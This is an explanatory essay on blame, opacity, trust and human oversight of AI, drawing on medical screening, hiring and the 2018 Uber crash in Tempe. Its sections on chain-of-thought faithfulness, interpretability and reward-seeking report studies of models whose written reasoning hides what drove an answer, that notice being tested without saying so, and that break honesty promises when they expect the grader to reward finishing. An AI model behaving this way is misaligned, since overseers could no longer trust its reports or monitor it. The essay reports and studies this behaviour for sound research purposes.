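| What the developer may not know | How to find out | Does opacity prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why the network gave this patient's scan a low score | Work out what happened inside the network | Yes |
| That the network misses faint tumours close to the heart | Look at the scans it got wrong in tests | No |
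| How many cancers the network misses | Count the misses in tests | No |

The knowledge condition usually concerns what people are doing and risking, not how the harm comes about. A landlord who knows that a boiler leaks carbon monoxide about one night in fifty can't defend himself by saying he doesn't know which valve is faulty. Similarly, if releasing the hospital's network was wrong, not knowing why it missed the two cancers doesn't make the release less wrong.

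The distinction is less clean than it looks in the table, because opacity removes one way of finding out that a kind of error exists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that opacity makes it hard to put limits on the errors a model might make. Tests reveal only the errors that the test cases happen to provoke. If engineers could read the rule the network used to tell wolves from huskies, they might discover its dependence on snow before anyone photographed a wolf in a town.

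This partly excuses the developer for a new kind of error if the tests were thorough, but not for errors the tests had already revealed. The developer also knows that it can't rule out surprises, which counts against releasing the model where a single one could kill many people. Amodei says this is one reason companies don't use AI in some safety-critical settings.

### An answer for the person affected

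Not knowing why a model gave an output matters more for answerability than for blame. Coeckelbergh gives two reasons why people who use AI need to be able to explain its results. One is the knowledge condition, which requires people to know what they are doing. Aristotle includes the instrument among the things a person may be ignorant of, and Coeckelbergh thinks that a judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the software produced it doesn't, in a sense, know what she is doing. The other reason, which may be more important, is that the defendant can rightly ask her to explain her decision.

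The argument from Aristotle is the weaker of the two. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, and they knew well enough what they were doing. But a defendant who asks why his prison sentence is longer has a claim to an answer, even if the score used in sentencing him is usually right.

Coeckelbergh argues that people owe this answer. Software that shows how a model works is useful insofar as it helps one person explain the decision to another. The explanation doesn't have to list every cause, since we don't expect that of one another. A good explanation tells the listener what they want and need to know, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people affected what that is. Where machines act too fast for anybody to give reasons, as in high-frequency trading, people can only ask "Why?" when it is too late, and society should consider whether to allow so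 much automation.

The patient with the missed tumour may want to know why the hospital relied on the network, how often it goes wrong, and why nobody looked at her scan again. The hospital can tell her this without looking inside the network. It can't tell her why her scan got a low score, but the score was a mistake, and she isn't asking anyone to justify it. But defendants and job applicants can't contest a decision against them without knowing the grounds for it. Opacity is therefore a bigger problem in courts and hiring than in medical screening. Amodei mentions that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation.

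*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people who direct AI agents should first have to give their reasons, and should be open to blame only if those reasons are inadequate. By this standard, a hospital that can justify its use of the network has met its obligation, even if the patient is still angry.

### Reasons for the user

Baum and colleagues think April needs more than an answer. They compare her with Berta, who suffers a similar harm in a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to resent, but people built and ran the system that harmed April, so April should be able to blame someone and demand an apology. The prospect of blame would also encourage recruiters to take care. They conclude that in many important decisions the system should only make a recommendation and give Herbert the reasons for it.

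A reason, in this sense, is a consideration that counts for or against a candidate, such as "she has never managed a team". A chart of the most active units in the network isn't one. Baum and colleagues base their argument on disagreements between the user and the system. Suppose Herbert thinks April is the best candidate and the system ranks her last. Without an explanation, he can't tell whether it has found a weakness he overlooked or is biased. If the screen shows that her race and gender lowered her score, he knows that following the recommendation means discriminating against her, and he has no excuse if he does it anyway. If the reason given is that she has never managed a team, he can check it against her CV.

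This assumes that a system has reasons to give. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be appropriate to explain an output by the system's own reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well.

But Herbert might be to blame even without an explanation. If a recruiter knows that such rankings are often biased and still lets an unexplained one decide an applicant's career, he exposes her to a risk he could have avoided by reading her application himself. Explanations may do more to prevent discrimination than to make blame possible, but they can prevent it only if they are true. If the system gives "no management experience" as the reason when her gender lowered her score, Herbert will feel more justified in rejecting her than he would with no explanation.

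### Where the blame goes

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fear that explanations can misdirect blame (*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, 2022). They distinguish transparent models, such as the scorecard, which a person can follow from start to finish, from opaque models that come with a separate explanation after each decision. One common kind of after-the-fact explanation identifies the detail that most affected the result, and another describes a small change that would have reversed it.

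Lima and colleagues criticize explanations produced after a decision. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon regards blame as a response to the reasons behind what someone did. When a system's output includes reasons, the system seems to have acted on them, so people may blame it and overlook the developer. They may also blame the person the decision was about. Suppose April reads in an explanation that she would have been shortlisted with two more years of experience. This suggests that she could have changed the outcome, but she may have no way to get the experience, and the developer may have changed the model by the time she does. Developers also decide which explanations people see, and could use this to protect themselves. Lima and colleagues therefore recommend transparent models and binding regulation.

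This is an argument, not an experiment, and Lima and colleagues acknowledge that people also blame algorithms that explain nothing. They don't discuss Herbert, but Baum and colleagues' proposal clearly shifts some blame, because it is meant to make the user responsible. A developer who sells a biased model with honest explanations has given Herbert the means to notice the bias. If he ignores what he sees, he is to blame for discriminating against April, and the developer is still to blame for knowingly selling a biased model.

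Explanations are also useful to engineers. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Responsible AI development, are explanations enough?* (2022) gives the example of a car that mistakes every stop sign for a speed sign. An engineer who understood the network well enough could correct that one fault instead of retraining the whole system, which might not fix it. But she would still need to know what the car ought to do, and in harder cases than stop signs, she couldn't learn that from an explanation of the network.

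### Can we believe what a model writes?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. Researchers call the text faithful if it matches what produced the answer. Tests suggest that it often doesn't, so it may not be what Herbert needs.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test of 16 models. The researchers removed one step from a model's written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. For most models it rarely did. The clearest exception was OpenAI's o4-mini, whose answer changed in 74% to 88% of cases on five of the six kinds of task, but in only 24% on the sixth, medical questions.

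An unchanged answer means that a reader can't tell from the text which steps of the written reasoning mattered. It doesn't prove that the reasoning was false. A doctor with three good grounds for a diagnosis will stick to it if you take one away.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), the models had to stay faithful to a source document, even when it conflicted with what they had been trained to favour. When GPT-4o departed from the document, its written reasoning was mostly about how the document was organised and never mentioned the departure. In 65% of cases overall, and 97% of those on safety and social topics, Claude's reasoning argued that the source was misinformation. Someone who read only Claude's reasoning would think it responsible and wouldn't realise that the model had replaced the task with a different one. A thoughtful paragraph about "team fit" could mislead a recruiter in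 the same way.

Newer models have replaced the ones used in these experiments, and we know less than we could about the newer ones. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, in different forms, while Google DeepMind doesn't report any systematically in its safety reports. Outside researchers have tested 18 leading models, so comparison is feasible. Some of what users don't know about these models is therefore due more to developers' secrecy than to the models' complexity.

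The problem may be getting worse. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Looking inside

The alternative is to study a model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change by December 2025.

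Cammarata is less cautious, and proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons (single units) even in the largest models. Some of the evidence comes from image networks, which are closer to the hospital's model than chatbots are. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. With ordinary improvements to the design, but no change in size or training data, they can interpret at least 99% of them. If this holds for medical scans, the developer will have a much weaker excuse for saying that nobody can understand the network. But knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step towards explaining why one patient's scan fell just below the threshold.

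*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe the activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. They judge a description by how closely the reconstruction matches the original activity. They found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

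The weakness is that nobody has an independent record of what the activity means. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* says that researchers can't directly check whether a description is accurate, so they measure the reconstruction instead. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about its user, such as gender or occupation. Applied to a language model that ranks job applicants, the method might show that the model had inferred April's gender from an application that never stated it, but not whether her gender affected the ranking. The developer could test that by changing details that hint at her race and gender, such as her name and the clubs she belongs to, while leaving her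 qualifications the same, and seeing whether her score goes up. This test doesn't require any understanding of the model's internals, so a developer that never tried it can't blame the model's complexity for failing to learn what the test would have shown.

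## When is it reasonable to trust a model nobody fully understands?

A developer can find out whether April's name affects her score without understanding how the model works. Defenders of opaque models think enough evidence of this kind makes it reasonable to trust such models. Others think a model that nobody understands doesn't deserve trust however well it performs, and some think trust is the wrong attitude towards any machine.

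### Disappointment and betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. When we trust people, we depend on their goodwill, which is why they can betray us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on his habits, which were so regular that they used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have let them down. Baier adds that we can go on relying on people after we stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, for example, customers may still buy food there because they expect the new security guards to deter poisoners.

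Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that we can rely on AI but can't trust it. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as its makers. Ryan grants that we can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But it has no goodwill towards us and can't commit to anything, so we can only predict what it will do from what it has done before. Ryan thinks such a prediction doesn't amount to trust even between people. Women may correctly predict that a sexist employer will treat them well because he fears legal trouble, but they don't trust him. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the responsibility of the companies behind it.

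Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend the opposite view. They think that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that having a function brings obligations of a kind. A heart's function is to pump blood, so that is what it should do. Similarly, the hospital's network should find cancers, and it is trustworthy at this to the extent that it tends to find them in normal conditions. Critics reply that a video site's recommendation system may have the function of keeping people watching, and may do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that such a system is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing the spread of conspiracy theories.

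Kelp and Simion also point out that AI is already much better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers, and that patients will suffer if they don't trust it. That is a good reason to tell patients how accurate a model is, but it doesn't show that "trust" is the right word. Everyday speech supports their view, since people say they trust Google Maps and don't trust their robot vacuum cleaner (Viehoff 2023). But a machine that fails hasn't betrayed anyone, just as a heart that stops beating hasn't. "Reliance" seems the clearer word for the hospital's attitude to its network, because it reserves moral expectations for people who can meet them.

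### The people behind the model

According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, when we say we trust an AI tool, we are speaking metaphorically about the people who design or use it. The philosopher Fei Song, whose view Kelp and Simion discuss, thinks we can trust an arrangement of people and machines if the people are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that an arrangement can treat some people unjustly even when every part works well. For example, a hospital might have conscientious radiologists and an accurate model but send follow-up appointments only by post, so that homeless patients never learn that their scans were flagged. So we also have to look at how the parts fit together.

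The patient can't test the network, so she has to trust the hospital. The hospital doesn't have to trust the developer in the same way, because it can demand test results, run its own tests and write penalties into the contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. Relying on a supplier of medical software in this way is sensible. If the network misses her tumour, that is only a failure on the network's part, but the hospital has betrayed her trust if it never opened the test report.

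Appeals for trust can also backfire. *Before and beyond trust* argues that asking for trust may make people withdraw if they doubt they have good reason to give it, and uses the example of care.data, an English scheme for sharing patients' medical records. A hospital will probably do better to publish its error rates than to ask for trust.

### A good track record

Doctors have prescribed aspirin without knowing how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, although it remains uncertain why it helps. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Some writers conclude that we should judge medical models by their results, and that preferring models that are less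 accurate but easier to understand may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) takes up that phrase to argue against this view.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support this position with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that if a process reliably produces correct results, we are justified in believing them even if nobody can follow the process. They also argue that software for explaining a model doesn't remove the problem, because people can't follow that software either and need some reason to believe it. By their own standard, we could test the explaining software and accept it if it proved reliable, so explanations can still be useful, but they can't replace testing.

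Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability is enough to justify acting on a result. A reliable model may justify a doctor's belief that a spot is probably cancer. Whether to operate depends on the patient's other illnesses and on what she wants, and the doctor still has to discuss this with her.

A track record is also evidence only about cases like those tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in great danger.

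A change in the patients can matter as much as a change in the task. Suppose the hospital starts screening younger people, of whom only 1 in 1,000 has lung cancer. In 10,000 scans the network will find about 10 cancers and falsely flag 999 healthy people. Only 1% of its flags will be right, compared with 9% before, even though the network hasn't changed.

The size of the test matters too. If the developer's test included only 100 cancers and the network found 98 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. The hospital should then prepare for about seven missed cancers a year instead of two.

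Even a well-tested model needs monitoring, because relying on past performance alone assumes that the future will be like the past. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls such trust "naïve". False flags are easy to monitor because follow-up scans soon reveal most of them, but missed cancers may not come to light until the patient falls ill. Checking a random sample won't help much, because a sample of 500 of the 8,912 cleared scans has only an 11% chance of including either of the two missed cancers. The hospital would do better to check, for every patient later diagnosed with lung cancer, whether the network had cleared an earlier scan.

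### Does trust require transparency?

von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that it does. Suppose you care deeply about climate change, and your broker, who knows this, earns you a good return by investing your money in coal. You could reasonably feel betrayed even though she did what you hired her to do. Von Eschenbach concludes that trust depends on how and why someone does a job as well as on whether they succeed, and that we can't know this about an opaque model.

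But you could catch the broker by reading a list of her investments, without knowing how she thinks. Similarly, a hospital can check whether its network misses more cancers in women than in men. The patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, and it is hard to see how the network could reach it in a way that conflicted with her values. The argument is much stronger for courts, because defendants have a claim to know the grounds for a sentence.

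Hatherley and colleagues make the more practical argument that clinicians may prefer readable models even when they are less accurate. For example, radiologists might follow up every flag from a simple scorecard that finds 80 of the 100 cancers, but dismiss a quarter of the network's flags because they can't see the reasons for them. If the dismissed flags are as likely to be right as the others, the radiologists would act on only about 74 of the 98 cancers the network found, and the less accurate model would save more patients.

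Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, and adding an explanation may not solve the problem. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a November 2026 review, explanations may increase clinicians' trust, reduce it or make no difference. In a 2025 review of the arguments about explainability, Blackman found a compelling case against letting opaque models work by themselves in medicine, but not against every medical use of them.

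Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* questions whether readable models can be as accurate as deep learning. Readable models depend largely on what people already understand about a disease. To keep up with deep learning, that understanding would have to grow as fast as the supply of data and computing power.

### A double standard?

Human experts such as radiologists also reason in ways nobody can directly observe. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) describes a debate about whether we unfairly demand more of AI than of people. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed regulations would require more transparency from AI than we normally require of people, and more than is necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there may be a double standard but think the higher standard is appropriate for AI.

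Ross thinks both sides compare AI with the wrong people. We expect ordinary people to explain important decisions in terms most of us can understand, but we don't expect this of experts. A patient can reasonably accept a specialist's diagnosis even though she couldn't fully follow the reasoning without similar training. Ross concludes that we want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, and that other evidence might do instead.

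The comparison with experts is helpful, but it leaves out important differences. Other specialists can follow a doctor's reasoning and warn the patient if it is bad, but nobody can do this for the network. A fault in the network can also harm patients in every hospital that uses it, while a radiologist's bad habit harms only her own patients. However, the developer can test the network on 10,000 old scans with known outcomes, which would take a radiologist months to read. So it is fair to ask for more test results from a network than from a newly hired radiologist, though it is less clear why we should also ask for a better explanation.

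### Relying on a model the right amount

People's trust in a model is calibrated if they rely on it as much as its performance justifies, and no more. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports a similar view among international experts, who agreed that we should promote only well-grounded trust.

Radiologists should rely much more on the hospital network's clear results than on its flags. Only 9% of the flags are right, but a clear result lowers a patient's chance of having lung cancer from 1% to about 0.02%.

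How much people should rely on the model can also depend on the kind of scan. Suppose a fifth of the scans come from old machines, with the following invented results.

| | New machines | Old machines | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Cancers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cancers found | 80 (100%) | 18 (90%) | 98 (98%) |
| Cancers missed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scans cleared | 7,128 | 1,784 | 8,912 |

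A radiologist who knows only the overall figure of 98% will rely too much on the network when she reads scans from the old machines. If the hospital can't reread all 8,912 cleared scans, it can start with the 1,784 from the old machines. That is a fifth of the work, and it would give radiologists a second chance to spot both missed cancers.

The hospital shouldn't be too confident about this pattern. Even if the network were equally good with old and new machines, both misses would fall among the old scans about 4% of the time. The network found all 80 cancers in scans from the new machines, but its true miss rate on them could still be nearly 4%. Hospitals that use the same network could learn more by pooling their results.

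### Nearly always right

It is harder to know how far to rely on a general-purpose language model, because it may succeed at one task and fail at another that looks almost the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, but their average score fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly, four times each.

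Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model with an independent 2% chance of error on every answer would give 16 correct answers in a row only 72% of the time. The best models did better than that, partly because many of their errors were repeated failures on the same questions. The hospital's network has fixed weights, so it always gives the same answer to the same scan, but it could still clear a tumour that it would have flagged if the patient had been lying at a slightly different angle.

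Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial reasoning question, while the models made few errors on the other three versions. A hospital that buys a second model from another company to check the first may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it hopes.

Kelly and colleagues' results show how badly we can misjudge models if we assume, as we usually do with people, that being able to do a hard task means being able to do an easy one. Human volunteers did best on questions about pictures, which were the models' worst category. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text.

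The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong. It didn't test networks trained only on medical scans. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, on about 9% of the questions they tried in the final set.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A model can do well in tests for reasons that won't hold up in use, like the network that looked for snow instead of wolves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a network for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Knowing the hospital can help predict pneumonia if some hospitals have many more pneumonia patients than others. A developer can detect the problem by testing the network on X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data.

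Højmark and colleagues study a related problem that is harder to detect. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program, scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to do whatever it predicts will score well. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, nobody can tell such a model from one that has learned the intended goal.

To tell them apart, the researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with these preferences reversed. Then they gave every copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

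| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. These figures don't measure how often released models behave this way, since the versions had no safety training and the experiments mostly involved coding. But they make good test results weaker evidence. A model that scores well on an honesty test may be honest only when it thinks the grader rewards honesty. More tests of the same kind won't reveal this if the model correctly guesses each time what the grader rewards.

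This worry would apply to a language model that drafted the radiologists' reports or an AI agent that booked follow-up scans, but it doesn't apply to the hospital's network, which has no beliefs about graders.

### Deciding whether to use a model

A hospital considering the network should compare it with what would happen without it. If its radiologists miss ten of every hundred cancers, a network that misses two could be worth having even though nobody fully understands it. If they miss only three, the gain may not justify 990 false flags.

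The hospital should test the network on its own past scans, including those from its old machines, before using it on patients. A three-month trial with new patients could reveal a disastrous fault, but it would include too few people with cancer to confirm the developer's figure of 98%. The hospital scans about 2,500 people in that time, of whom 25 have cancer. Even if the network found all 25, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%.

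The strength of the evidence should determine what the network is allowed to do. With a modest track record, it could act as a second reader. Radiologists would still read every scan, and the network's flags would prompt them to look again. If the network missed something, the patient would be no worse off than without it, provided the radiologists hadn't become less careful by relying on it. Letting the network clear scans that no radiologist reads would require much stronger evidence.

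If the hospital uses a language model or an agent, it should also check samples of the model's ordinary work, without giving the model any sign that it is being tested. It should let the model act on its own only in tasks where staff can notice and correct a mistake in time.

Before the hospital starts using any model, it should decide what would make it stop. It might suspend the network if the share of flags that turn out to be cancer falls from 9% to 5% over several months, or if the hospital traces more than a set number of late diagnoses to scans the network had cleared. A manager who sets these limits only after a bad month will be tempted to choose ones the network has not yet crossed.

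## Does a human reviewer become responsible for the output?

Even a hospital with sensible limits on its neural network may want a radiologist to approve every result. She might catch the network's mistakes, and once she has signed the report, patients have somebody to hold responsible for it.

Her signature shows that reviewing was her task, but not that she met the control and knowledge conditions. To meet them, she needs time to examine the scan, the information to judge it, the skill to notice an error and the authority to overrule the network. If a full reading takes five minutes, reading the 8,912 scans that the network clears each year would take about 740 hours. If the hospital allows her 25 hours a year, she has about ten seconds for each scan, and her approval adds very little to the network's result.

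In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) oppose fully automated medicine but mention a legal principle that may excuse people who break a rule under exceptional pressure. A radiologist with ten seconds per scan seems to deserve an excuse, even though the pressure on her is routine. But because it is routine, her managers know about it, and they are the ones who could change her schedule.

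### Following a machine's wrong advice

More time may not be enough, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the network didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

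Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

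| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI system was imaginary, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy one that was wrong so often. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real product. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers typically found 71% of these on their own but 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often when they used the software.

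In another 14 cases, the software marked something suspicious in a healthy woman. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the software and 21% without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers therefore advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But the readers cleared more women the second time in both sets of cases. Because everyone read without AI first, we can't tell how much of this increase was due to the software and how much to a general shift towards clearing.

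These results don't show that the software does more harm than good. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test because the researchers had selected them, whereas the hospital's network misses 2 in 100. If a radiologist's chance of catching each of those two fell from 71% to 39%, the hospital would miss about 0.6 more cancers a year, which is far fewer than the eight extra cancers the network finds if radiologists alone would have missed ten. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that AI support made readers more accurate on average over 150 mammography examinations. So a radiologist and a network may do well together even if she is poor at catching the network's mistakes.

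Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, advice from a fictitious AI about ear infections misled medical students and every group of doctors except those with at least 11 years' experience. But most of the readers in Taib and colleagues' study had more experience than that. Distrust may not be enough protection either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. However, a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists found that they relied little on AI overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that explanations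 don't consistently help.

The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane calls automation bias "invisible from the inside" (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). A radiologist who misses a tumour because of this bias may not realise that the software has changed how she looks at scans. It seems unfair to blame her if most careful colleagues would have missed it in the same conditions. The hospital has less of an excuse, because it can read the research on the bias and measure the effect on its own staff.

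### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with driving software added by Uber. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands close to the wheel and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

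| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's way | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still out of the way | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
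| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

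The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the driving software was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

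Uber was therefore relying on Vasquez to prevent a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

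Uber could have foreseen that an operator would stop paying attention. The NTSB says humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and it cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures that are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It recorded the operators on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

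The NTSB, which explains accidents but doesn't assign blame, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed whether anyone had committed a crime, because the local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. It referred Vasquez's conduct to the police for further investigation.

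Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

By then Uber had put a second operator back in its test cars, started monitoring operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It had solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. So the company had much more control over the risk than its reliance on Vasquez might suggest.

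### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash.

Vasquez fits this description only partly. Uber's rules forbade phones, nobody made her watch the show, and she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. She had enough control and knowledge to deserve some blame. But prosecutors charged her and cleared the company that had left her alone with a task people do badly. Uber's managers could be to blame without Vasquez being any less so. (Civil courts can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, as a Florida jury did in a 2025 case against Tesla.)

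Suppose Vasquez had been watching the road but, after 19 uneventful minutes, had taken four seconds to realise that the car wasn't going to stop. She would then have done about as well as one could expect of anyone, and blaming her would be a much clearer example of what Elish describes. The radiologist with ten seconds per scan is in a similar position.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that automated systems should be under "meaningful human control", which takes more than having a person present. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains its two requirements. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so its behavior would change if those reasons changed. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands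 what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for its conduct.

Uber's car failed the tracking requirement because the software didn't respond in time to a person crossing the road, which was a reason to brake. It is less clear whether the tracing requirement was met. The engineers could know how the software handled an object it had reclassified, but they weren't in the car. The car didn't alert Vasquez, who was inside, when it delayed braking. A manager who understood both the software's limits and the operators' likely inattention would have come closest to meeting the tracing requirement.

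A system can also respond to immediate reasons but not to broader ones. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a car that slows, merges and gives way correctly but doesn't respond to its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

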